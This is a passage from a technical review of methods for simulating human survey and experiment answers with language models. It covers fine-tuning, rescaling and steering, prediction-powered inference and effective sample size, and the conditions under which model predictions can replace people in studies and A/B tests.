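| About 230 people, balanced | 338 | 9 |

Fine-tuning on 30 people was enough to make the model's answers about as varied as human ones. Every fine-tuned model also at least halved the distance between the simulated and human distributions. But the model trained on 30 randomly chosen people reproduced none of the 13 results. All 30 had seen the same version of the experiment, so their answers contained no information about how people react to a different announcement.

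Larger samples gave better results, though even the best model produced significant results for three of the nine coefficients that were not significant among people. A perfect score is too strict a standard, because repeating the study with new participants would probably also miss some of the 13 results.

Fine-tuning also made the simulated robbers act more sensibly on their beliefs. Without it, they almost always attacked the beach they considered most likely to be protected. Real participants did so 24.7% of the time, and the two models trained on data from about 230 people did so 23.8% and 24.4% of the time.

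#### A pilot survey with many answers per person

In the Korean survey on COVID-19 claims, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on a pilot sample of 74 respondents. Each had responded to 36 claims, which gave 2,664 responses for training. The team compared a model that wrote its rating as text with one that had a small added classifier, which gave a probability for each possible response.

| Method | Distance from human distribution | Individual-level correlation | Match of relationships |
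|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one claim at a time, no examples | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned, text output | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned, classifier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The last column compares the simulated and human relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With the classifier, fine-tuning did best on all three measures, although only its advantage on the distribution clearly exceeds the uncertainty. With text output, fine-tuning did worse than the prompt on all three. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

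The good overall results did not hold for conservatives. Among the 215 in the test data, the match of relationships fell from 0.85 to 0.40 (confidence interval 0 to 0.65). A pilot of 74 people probably contained only about a dozen conservatives to learn from.

#### Training on hundreds of experiments

A researcher with few labels can also start from a model that someone else has fine-tuned on many. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and used it to fine-tune the open-weight model Qwen2.5 14B.

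For studies that were not in the training data, the resulting model's predicted distributions were 36% closer to the human ones than those of the original Qwen model, and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. The comparison with GPT-4o is more useful, since a researcher would otherwise choose a stronger model than the original Qwen. When the model had trained on some of a study's conditions, its predictions for the remaining conditions improved by 71%, about twice the gain for unseen studies.

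*Centaur* is the corresponding model for psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2025 as "a foundation model to predict and capture human cognition". Critics dispute its generality. It was among the models that failed Schröder and colleagues' test with reworded moral scenarios. Wang, Hunt and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which Centaur behaved systematically differently from people. As a digital twin in Peng and colleagues' mega-study, it did no better than ordinary GPT-4.1.

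The objection to Centaur is that its training seems to help much less with experiments unlike earlier ones, which are the experiments researchers most want predictions for. These tests do not show that Centaur fails on experiments like those in its training data.

#### How much fine-tuning adds to rescaling

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) compared the two approaches on the same 14 sets of human judgements, including ratings of summaries and chatbot replies. They also tested their own method, *steering*, which adds a small learned correction to the numbers passing through one layer of the model without changing its weights. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between predicted and human distributions for Qwen2.5 7B.

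| Method | Distance from human distributions |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.565 |
| Best rescaling method | 0.377 |
| Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 |

Rescaling achieved 83% as much improvement as fine-tuning. Steering came closer to fine-tuning, with 115,000 trained parameters instead of 10.1 million. It also raised the rank correlation with average human ratings from 0.449 to 0.579. None of the other methods in that comparison, which all left the weights unchanged, exceeded 0.474. Changing the model's internal processing therefore seems most worthwhile when the model's ranking is poor.

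Fine-tuning also limits the researcher to models that allow it, which may be weaker than the best one available. When Jiang and Liu fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the OpinionQA training data, its error on question averages was 0.662, higher than the 0.621 for unadjusted GPT-4o.

### When the new question is different

All of these methods assume that the model will make the same kinds of errors on new questions as on the labelled ones. They differ in what they need and in what happens when that assumption is wrong.

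| Method | What it needs | Failure on a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | A few rated items | Applies the old correction to an error of another size or direction |
| Conversion table | A few items for each label | Has no entry for a new label, and misconverts one whose meaning has changed |
| Regression on shares | Group results for a few questions | Flattens distributions that were already accurate |
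| Bridge | From 20 labels, more with features, and rating probabilities | Corrects for features that no longer matter in the same way |
| Network on many answers | In the published test, hundreds of questions | Applies patterns learned from unrelated questions |
| Steering | Labels for each task and access to the model's internals | Gives corrections that transfer poorly to other tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Dozens to millions of answers and a model that allows training | Gives plausible answers based on the old questions |

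A correction can increase the error as well as reduce it. If a model overrates shampoos by 1 point and underrates razors by 0.5, a correction learned from shampoos changes the error for razors from −0.5 to −1.5. A line can also give impossible values. In the earlier example, a new product with a prediction of 2.5 would get a rescaled prediction of 0.2, although the scale starts at 1. The researcher can at least see from an impossible value that something is wrong, whereas a fine-tuned model always returns an answer that looks normal.

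A correction can transfer when the scale and the task stay the same. Van den Burg and colleagues learned a conversion table from ratings of how coherent a model's reasoning was on one set of problems, then applied it to three other sets that used the same labels. For Claude and Llama, it worked almost as well as tables learned from the new sets. For Mixtral, it raised agreement with people on one set from 35% to 66%, but a table learned from that set's own labels would have raised it to 77%.

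The evidence for steering is less encouraging. Lyu and colleagues report limited transfer from one set of judgements to another and mixed results when the training set was small.

As with few-shot prompts, researchers can check for these failures only by testing the model on whole questions or products that they held out. A fine-tuned model can memorise the answers it trained on, so its error on them may be close to zero even when its error elsewhere is large. Rectification therefore needs human labels that the model has not seen.

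## Correcting an estimate with a random sample of human answers

Rescaling and fine-tuning usually bring predictions closer to human answers, but neither guarantees a correct average on a new question. *Rectification* does, for one estimate at a time. The researcher asks a random sample of people the new question, measures the model's average error on them, and subtracts that error from the model's estimate for everyone.

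The best-known form of this correction is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. Suppose a company wants to know how its customers would rate a product from 1 to 5. It has profiles of 10,100 customers, asks a random 100 of them for their ratings, and uses a model to predict the ratings of all 10,100.

| Group | Human mean | Model mean |
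|---|---|---|
| 100 customers who answered | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| 10,000 other customers | unknown | 3.55 |

The model's average for the customers who answered is 0.50 too high. Removing the same error from its average for the others gives

estimate = 3.55 + (3.10 − 3.60) = 3.05.

The model's contribution is easier to see if the same sum starts from the human answers: 3.10 + (3.55 − 3.60) = 3.05. The model predicts slightly higher ratings for the 100 customers than for the rest, which suggests that the random draw included a few too many people with favourable profiles. The estimate is therefore 0.05 below the human mean. The model's error of 0.50 is in both of its averages, so it cancels out.

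A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 that controls how much of this adjustment to make:

estimate = human mean + λ × (model mean for the others − model mean for those who answered).

At λ = 0 the estimate is the plain human mean, 3.10. It is 3.075 at λ = 0.5 and 3.05 at λ = 1. With y for a person's answer, m for the model's prediction of it, n for the number of human answers and N for the number of other people with predictions, the variance is

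Var(estimate) = Var(y − λm) / n + λ² Var(m) / N.

The first term is the uncertainty from having few human answers. The second is the uncertainty from having a limited number of predictions, and it is tiny when N is 10,000.

### The guarantee and its conditions

If the researcher fixes λ in advance, the model's errors can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, however large they are. Both model averages are taken over random samples of the same population, so their difference averages zero over repeated studies. The human mean is already unbiased, and adding a term that averages zero keeps it unbiased.

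The correction works only if the people who answer are a random sample. Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's errors but not the survey's. If dissatisfied customers ignore the invitation, the human mean is too high and so is the corrected estimate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives the same warning about nonresponse. Unequal chances of selection are less of a problem, because survey weights can account for them when the researcher knows them.

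The other profiles must also come from the same population as those with human answers. Suppose the company took the 10,000 profiles from a list of older customers, for whom the model predicts ratings 0.2 higher. At λ = 1, the estimate would rise by 0.2 even though no human answer had changed. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) suggests preventing this by drawing both groups from the same list or panel at the start.

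Finally, the researcher has to use the same model and prompt for both groups, and keep the 100 answers out of the prompt and the training data. If the model had already seen the answers, its error could look like zero, and the estimate would return to the uncorrected 3.55. Choosing λ from the same answers causes a milder version of this problem. The usual remedy, *cross-fitting*, is to split the answers in two and choose the λ for each half using the other half.

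For averages, PPI follows the logic of the *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians have studied since at least the 1970s. *Design-based supervised learning* (Naoki Egami and colleagues, 2023) also corrects predictions with a random sample of human labels. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) treats that method as the case λ = 1. Sociologists know the approach through *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which applies PPI to studies that combine human participants with model predictions.

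### How much a model can add

The variance formula also sets a limit on what a model can contribute. When predictions are plentiful, only the first term matters:

Var(y − λm) = Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, m) + λ² Var(m).

This variance is smallest at λ = Cov(y, m) / Var(m), which is the slope of the least-squares line used for rescaling. At that value, the variance of the estimate is Var(y)(1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the individual-level correlation between answers and predictions. A survey without a model would need n / (1 − ρ²) people, the *effective sample size*, to be equally precise.

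| Correlation ρ | Value of 100 human answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 33% |
| 0.71 | about 200 | about 100% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 426% |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation ρ, so it is small at ordinary correlations. At the average correlation of 0.197 in Peng and colleagues' mega-study of digital twins, 100 human answers with the correction would give an estimate about as precise as 104 without it.

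A model's accuracy on averages doesn't improve the corrected estimate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the same value, close to the human average, for everyone. Its own estimate would be good, but it adds nothing to the human answers because identical predictions can't reveal whether the sample contains too many favourable people. If a model instead predicts every person's answer exactly one point too high, the correction removes the error completely. Rescaling the predictions linearly leaves ρ unchanged, so it doesn't raise the limit either.

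The relevant correlation changes when the cases are things instead of people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers studies in which experts rate the output of AI systems and the goal is the average rating over all outputs. The correlation is then measured across outputs, where models usually do better. But if one person rates each output, that person's quirks limit ρ. At the single-rater reliability of 0.39 from the *SCRIBE* study, a perfect model could add at most 64%.

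### Why full weight can do harm

At λ = 1, the formula becomes Var(y) + Var(m) − 2 Cov(y, m). This is larger than Var(y), the figure without any model, whenever the covariance is less than half of Var(m). The same condition in terms of the correlation is

ρ < (standard deviation of predictions) / (2 × standard deviation of human answers).

In the mega-study, the median ratio of variation in predictions to variation in human answers was 0.63. At that ratio, full weight improves the estimate only if the correlation between predictions and answers exceeds about 0.32. With a correlation of 0.197, full weight would make 100 human answers only as informative as 87 used without predictions, while the best weight, about 0.31, would make them as informative as 104. Full weight does worse because it subtracts the predictions from the answers, and when the two are weakly correlated, most of their noise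 adds up instead of cancelling.

The threshold rises to 0.5 if the predictions vary as much as human answers. Sampling answers at random to make them look more realistic can therefore make them worse for this purpose. Each random draw adds variation unrelated to the person.

Such weak correlations are common. Ye and Yoganarasimhan examined 68 questions from Toubia and colleagues' digital-twin survey and 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey. Giving the model's answers full weight did not reduce the variance for most of the 68 questions. The best λ was zero, which means ignoring the model's answers, for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133 political questions, or about a third of the total.

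With the ideal λ, the corrected estimate can't be worse than the human mean. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from a small sample, which adds a little error, so a very weak model can still make the estimate slightly worse.

### A test with 100 human answers

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on three questions from two US surveys. In the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, about 8,500 people reported what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the researchers used their answers to estimate average energy intake (1,766 kcal). In the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, 691 people compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and 643 people rated how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

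The researchers simulated the answers in four ways. Two methods prompted a model, one with demographic facts and the other with a description of the person that another model had written from their earlier answers. The other two used models fine-tuned on earlier waves of the same survey or on SubPOP, a separate collection of 3,229 opinion questions. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models. For each question, they picked 100 people at random for the correction and treated everyone else's answers as unknown.

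The table gives the average error in the estimated mean, as a percentage of the true mean, and the gain in effective sample size for each question. The corrected results use the λ that the researchers estimated to be best.

| Simulation method | Error before | Error after | Gain, diet | Gain, living standards | Gain, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
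| Prompt with description | 50.8% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The uncorrected estimates were unusable. On the diet question, the SubPOP models' estimate was nearly 5,000 kcal a day, an error of 181%. Correction at λ = 1 reduced the average errors to between 7% and 19%, but it also lowered the effective sample size by 32% to 43%, so averaging the 100 human answers alone would have been better.

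The paper's main result is that error fell from as much as 86% to about 5% or less, but most of that improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The estimated λ averaged about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human means. Krsteski and colleagues call the remaining error "bias", but they measure how far the estimates miss in either direction, which includes the sampling error of any survey of 100 people.

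The results for individual models support this reading. On the diet question, one fine-tuned version of Mistral had an uncorrected error of 360% and another had 2.8%. After correction, the errors were 3.7% and 3.4%. The apparent advantage of fine-tuned models in the corrected estimates also mostly disappears in these results.

The gain in effective sample size, which measures the model's own contribution, was at most about 14% in the main results. A gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In the results for individual models, the largest gain was 17.8%, for GPT-4o mini on the diet question.

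On the Supreme Court question, the models made poor use of the profiles. The respondents' party correlated with their answers at 0.51. Under the formula for effective sample size, using party alone in place of the model's prediction could have given a gain of about 34%, compared with the 1.0% to 2.6% gained from the models.

A further test used a question from Toubia and colleagues about how much money people would want before joining a risky vaccine trial. Correction again removed most of the error, but the gains were only 0.8% to 1.8%. Using people's own earlier answers as the predictions gave a gain of 584%, because people tended to give the same answer again.

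#### Correction or fine-tuning

The same human label can't be used for both fine-tuning and correction, so researchers have to divide their labels between the two. Krsteski and colleagues tried different splits of 1,000 human answers on the diet question. The error was smallest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. The error averaged 1.2% when fine-tuning received 200 or fewer and 3.0% when it received 600 or more. Larger fine-tuning samples increased the gain in effective sample size, but only from 0.3% to 1.2%.

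The formula shows why fine-tuning is a poor use of labels here. Using half of the labels for fine-tuning halves the sample for the correction, so the fine-tuned model would have to double the value of the remaining labels to make up for the loss. This requires a correlation of 0.71. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most labels for correction, unless the researcher mainly wants a good simulator for follow-up questions.

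#### Groups and individuals

Correcting the overall average can increase the error for a particular group. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the diet predictions by the same amount, the error fell for six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A reliable estimate for women needs a correction based on women's answers, so its effective sample size depends on how many women answered.

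The individual predictions also stay as weak as before. Women aged 66 to 70 with the same recorded weight range, ethnicity and diet type ate anything from about 500 to 2,500 kcal, and the model could not have predicted this difference from their profiles.

### Language models against conventional predictors

The formula works with any prediction, so the language model's predictions need to be compared with those of ordinary statistical methods. Wei and Zhu made this comparison for 83 outcomes, 37 of them opinions and social indicators from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health measures from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. The additional profiles came from the American Community Survey, which covers more than three million people a year but doesn't include these questions.

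The conventional predictor combined several statistical methods and was trained on earlier years of the same surveys. The language models received each person's demographic profile and the question. The table shows average gains in effective sample size. The last two columns are for regression coefficients, which describe how answers differ with age or education when other characteristics stay the same.

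| Survey and predictor | Averages | Age coefficient | Education coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, conventional | 12.2% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Health, best language model | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Opinions, conventional | 7.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Opinions, best language model | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

In a survey of 3,544 people, the size of the General Social Survey, the conventional predictor improves estimates of average opinions as much as about 270 additional interviews would, and the language model as much as about 100. The conventional predictor did best on outcomes that depend heavily on people's circumstances. Its gain was equivalent to around 35% more interviews for self-rated health and some physical limitations, and a little over 20% more for computer use and home ownership. The gains were much smaller for most political and social attitudes.

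Coefficients usually gained less than averages because improving a coefficient requires predicting how the outcome varies with one variable when the others are held fixed. A model can correctly predict that older people report worse health and still add little information about how health changes with age among people with the same education.

The case for using a language model is stronger when a question is new, because a conventional predictor has no earlier answers to learn from. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.443 without training on any of those answers. A conventional predictor reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers and 0.46 after 1,000. A correlation of 0.443 could add about 24% to the effective sample size. But self-rated health is a familiar question and one of the most predictable in the study, so the model would probably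 do worse on a new one.

### Experiments

To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher corrects the average in each group, then subtracts the control average from the treatment average. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives several such estimators that are unbiased even in small samples. Some use a separate λ for each group, which helps when the model predicts one group's answers better than the other's.

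The model can also predict how each unlabelled person would answer under both conditions. The *difference-in-predictions* estimator averages the difference between each person's two predictions, then corrects that average with the human data. If the model predicts that someone gives high ratings in general, both predictions rise and the difference between them changes little.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, gives an example in which a researcher has $5,000, each participant costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The researcher could spend the whole budget on 1,000 participants. The software instead recommends recruiting 970 and buying pairs of predictions for 7,500 other people, which cuts the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, as much as nearly doubling the number of participants would.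 However, the example uses invented data in which predictions correlate with answers at about 0.64 to 0.77, and real models rarely predict individuals that well.

The invented data also break the method's condition that the treatment must not influence the predictions. The code calculates each prediction from the person's outcome, which already includes the treatment effect for the treated half. The true effect is 0.3, but with these predictions the difference-in-predictions estimator at λ = 1 has an expected value of only 0.135. On the guide's data it gives 0.145, with a smaller standard error than the estimate from the human data alone. A real study avoids this error if the model sees only information that the treatment could not have influenced.

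Predictions can also help when every participant has a human or real-world outcome. Random assignment can by chance put more promising cases in one group, and a prediction made without knowledge of the assignment can correct for this imbalance. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tested this on a trial that randomly made some scientific papers free to read and compared the papers' citation counts three years later.

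Direct predictions tended to be too uniform. In another of their datasets, GPT-4o mini predicted that none of 1,003 defendants would be arrested again. Lowe and colleagues therefore had the model compare cases in pairs, asked about each pair in both orders, and scored each case by the share of comparisons it won. For the 1,248 papers, the model read the abstracts and judged, for example, which of two papers would receive more citations or which was more creative.

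In the best setting, the scores improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. Most of the gain came from turning the abstracts into numbers that a statistical model could use. Tests on datasets without text showed that the language model's general knowledge also helped, but only in some contexts. The comparisons for the papers cost $70.

These papers date from 2007, so the model could have learned during training which of them became well known. If free access had made some of them well known, a score based on that knowledge would include part of the effect the trial was meant to measure. A new experiment doesn't have this problem.

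Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?*, propose a related method that calibrates the model's predictions and then weights them by how informative they are. They prove that the method's estimates approach the true effect as the sample grows, even if the predictions are biased.

### How many human labels are needed

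Kim's method starts with the number of human ratings that a study without a model would need, n*. The researcher then estimates ρ² from a pilot study and decides how many cases the model will rate. If N is now the total number of cases, including those that people also rate, Kim's variance formula gives the required number of human ratings as

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a model. With ρ² = 0.70, it would need 65 human ratings if it also used 2,000 model ratings, or 93 if it used only 400. However many model ratings it uses, it needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human ratings, which is 60 here. If the correlation were 0.2 (ρ² = 0.04), the study would still need 193 human ratings alongside 2,000 model ratings.

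Model predictions for ten unlabelled cases per labelled one give 91% of the reduction in variance that an unlimited number would. A few predictions per human label are therefore not quite enough, but there is little point in having thousands.

The main risk is that the pilot study overestimates ρ². If the pilot gives 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the 65 human ratings are worth about 126 instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends using a deliberately low estimate or checking a range of values. A researcher can also compute the final interval from the main study's data, so that it reflects the lower precision if the pilot was too optimistic.

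### Where to spend them

A survey with many questions doesn't have to put all of them to the same number of people. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the variance that remains after the best correction the *rectification difficulty*, A. When the best λ lies between 0 and 1, A = Var(y)(1 − ρ²). The most efficient number of human answers for a question is proportional to

√(w × A / c),

where w is the importance of the question and c is the cost of an answer.

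Ye and colleagues report that A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across the 68 questions in Toubia and colleagues' survey. Suppose a company can afford a total of 400 answers to the easiest and hardest of these questions, and the two are equally important. It should collect about √(0.239 / 0.024) ≈ 3.2 times as many answers to the hard question as to the easy one, or about 304 and 96. The sum of the two variances is then 21% lower than with 200 answers each.

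A is unknown before anyone has answered, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan train a statistical model to predict it from the wording of a new question. They train it on old questions that have both human and language-model answers. Compared with asking every question equally often and simply averaging the human answers, their method reduced the expected squared error by 11.4% in Toubia and colleagues' survey and by 10.5% in the election study.

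Most of this improvement came from collecting more human answers for some questions and fewer for others. When every question had the same number of answers, PPI++ reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Such small gains mean that A was usually close to the plain variance of people's answers. A company could therefore probably get much of the benefit without a model's predictions, by asking more people the questions on which people disagree most.

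Ye and colleagues instead estimate A during the survey and keep collecting new answers to the questions where those answers should reduce the error most. This required up to 4.5% fewer human answers than equal allocation with the same correction in real survey data, and up to 22.7% fewer in artificial data with larger differences between questions.

The same principle applies to different types of cases within one study. If a model judges some types of chatbot reply well and others badly, people should rate more of the second type. In Kim's calculations, this reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, but by barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

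### False precision from simulated respondents

All these methods use human answers to the new question. Without those answers, a standard error calculated from simulated answers measures only the randomness of the simulation. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a question on which the true share is 40% and the model's long-run share is 60%. The table shows the usual 95% interval when the simulated share is exactly 60%.

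| Simulated respondents | 95% interval | Contains the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | Yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | No |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | No |

The error is 20 percentage points in every row. Adding simulated respondents narrows the interval around the wrong number, so the largest simulation is the most misleading because it looks the most reliable.

Huang and colleagues use this problem to measure a model's quality. They take old questions with known human answers, simulate a growing number of answers to each, and check how often the resulting intervals miss the human average. They then find the largest number of simulated answers that keeps misses acceptably rare. After an adjustment for the extra width they build into the intervals, this is roughly the number of people whose answers would be as informative as the model's.

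Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o did best on 385 US opinion questions, where its simulated answers were as informative as real answers from about 58 people. On 412 mathematics questions for school pupils, where the task was to predict the share of pupils who would answer correctly, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 people or fewer. A survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and simulating 10,000 answers with GPT-4o would not make its estimate of public opinion more precise than that.

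Unlike effective sample size in PPI, this number describes a model used without human answers on a new question, and it assumes that the new question is similar to the old ones. Even then, the intervals are reliable only on average across questions. A model worth 58 people on average can be badly wrong about a particular question, and researchers would need human answers to that question to detect the error.

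Pooling real and simulated respondents leaves the bias of the simulated answers in the estimate. Suppose 40% of the population would say yes to a question. If 40% of 100 real respondents say yes and a researcher adds 900 simulated respondents, 60% of whom say yes, the combined share is 58%. The usual formula for 1,000 respondents gives a 95% interval of 55% to 61%, which excludes the true value.

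PPI avoids this because the first term of its variance depends on the number of human answers. In the product example, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the model's predictions, the mean of the 100 human answers alone has a standard error of 0.100. PPI with the best λ reduces this to 0.087, and a million more predictions would not reduce it further.

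## When a model may replace people and when it may not

Rectification reduces the number of people a researcher has to ask, but it still needs human answers to every new question. A researcher who replaces people altogether has to trust the model on a question that nobody has answered. Researchers usually do this after finding that the model matched people in a related setting, an approach that Hullman and colleagues call *validate-then-simulate*.

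Researchers may apply a validated model to a setting similar to the one where they tested it, or to a very different one. Some validate a model on one version of a game and then change the number of rounds. Others find that a model matches people in trust games and then make claims about human trust in general. Centaur's developers wrote that it could simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

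### Why a match elsewhere is not enough

Hullman and colleagues argue that a match between model and human answers in one setting cannot rule out bias in another. They build on Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who set out two conditions under which researchers could safely replace human answers with model predictions.

One condition for replacing people with a model is that it has not trained on the questions researchers want to ask. If the training text contained the test questions but not the new ones, the test overstates the model's accuracy on the new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers may have to use questions written after training ended. They can also test the model on a random sample from a complete set of possible questions, as Manning and Horton did with their games. The result is valid for that set even if the model has memorised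 parts of it.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a study on whether donations differ by political affiliation. Suppose supporters of one party donate $22 on average, supporters of an equally large party donate $18, and the model predicts $20 for everyone. Its overall average is exactly right and it misses each party by only $2, but the $4 difference has disappeared. If Z is 1 for supporters of the first party and 0 for the others, the bias in the estimated difference is

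Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z) = −1 / 0.25 = −4.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy biased a regression estimate by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher would need human answers from a new setting to show that a model's errors are harmless there. The researcher could then analyse those answers directly or combine them with the model's predictions through prediction-powered inference.

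### Exploratory and confirmatory research

The critique matters most for *confirmatory research*, which tests a hypothesis derived from a theory and reports the result as a finding. Readers rely on the study's stated error rates, and model predictions can make those rates wrong without any visible sign. *Exploratory research* searches many possible hypotheses for a few that deserve a proper test. A false lead uses up a follow-up study, but that study also exposes the mistake. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider unadjusted simulations acceptable for exploration, as long as the final test uses human participants.

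Even then, simulation doesn't always make the search more efficient. Keeping every design that gives a significant simulated result would hardly help, because in Cui and colleagues' study GPT-4 produced such results almost as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one.

Ranking designs by predicted effect size should work better, since GPT-4 ordered effects well in the *Nature* study, but the ranking is least reliable for small effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which simulations predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 causal links, and both failures involved smaller effects. Jessica Hullman's *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) adds that many behavioural studies look for small effects, so a slight bias can mislead exploratory work too.

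### Predictions as surrogate outcomes

Companies face the same problem with A/B tests, experiments that randomly show each user one of two versions of a page or product. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when model predictions could take the place of users' behaviour. All three work for Spotify, the music streaming company, which summarised the analysis in August 2026 in *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*

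A model's prediction of a human judgement can be treated as a *surrogate outcome*, an idea from medicine. A drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes because waiting for strokes would take years. This substitution works only if the drug affects strokes entirely through blood pressure. If the drug lowers blood pressure but also causes blood clots, the trial can make a harmful drug look good.

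For a language model, the corresponding condition is that the prediction captures everything through which the treatment acts on the outcome. For average effects, it is

E[Y | W, X, Y\*] = E[Y | X, Y\*],

where Y is the user's behaviour, W the version shown, X the user's characteristics and Y\* the model's prediction. In other words, users with the same characteristics and the same prediction behave the same on average, whichever version they saw.

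If a new design keeps the text of a page but makes it load two seconds more slowly, a model that reads only the text predicts the same click rate for both versions. Its predicted effect is therefore zero, even if many users leave. Rescaling can't fix this, because it would have to turn the same prediction into two different human averages.

Persson and colleagues also require *comparability*, which means the relation between predictions and behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. If both conditions hold, a company can use past experiments to learn a function that converts predictions into expected human outcomes. The effect of a new treatment is then the difference between the two versions' average converted predictions.

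The researchers illustrated a failure with artificial data. They learned the conversion from two old treatments and applied it to a new one that had an additional effect the predictions did not capture. The conversion underestimated the new treatment's effect, giving 0.58 instead of 0.72, although it had overestimated the effect for the old treatments, giving 0.42 instead of 0.30.

#### A test on headlines

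Persson and colleagues then used real A/B tests from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for its articles between 2013 and 2015. In 417 tests, one headline was phrased as a question and the other was not. Visitors clicked slightly less often on the questions. The researchers had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the results. They then converted these averages into estimates of human click rates, using a straight line and two more flexible methods based on decision trees.

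| Estimate | Effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, unadjusted | −0.045 | 39% |
| Model, straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Model, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The paper concludes that the tree methods close the gap with the human effect because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But their best estimates still recover only about two thirds of the effect, and the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

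The unadjusted predictions understated the effect, whereas GPT-4 exaggerated effects in the *Nature* study and in Cui and colleagues' replications. A researcher who shrank the predicted effects because of those studies would have made the headline estimate worse. The models and outcomes differed across these studies, but they may also differ whenever a researcher applies a correction in a new setting.

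Spotify describes the headlines as a near-ideal case, since the treatments are short texts and the outcome is a click. The conditions are harder to defend for a new layout, recommendation algorithm or price. A company can test them only on past experiments, and they become less plausible the more a new treatment differs from those already tried. The conversion may also stop working when the provider updates the model.

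### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful. They identify five problems with simulated participants and consider them all tractable: too little diversity, systematic errors about social groups, sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), "alienness" (humanlike answers that come from non-humanlike processes), and poor generalisation to new settings. To reduce sycophancy, for example, they suggest asking the model to act as an expert predicting people's answers instead of playing the respondent.

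Progress between generations of models supports their optimism. The correlation between predicted and measured treatment effects, adjusted for measurement error, was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.84 for members of the public. But newer models had no clear advantage in two later comparisons, Cummins's simulations and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit. Anthis and colleagues also point out that the GPT-4 result doesn't show how the model did on effects that people found hard to predict, where it would be most useful for discovery.

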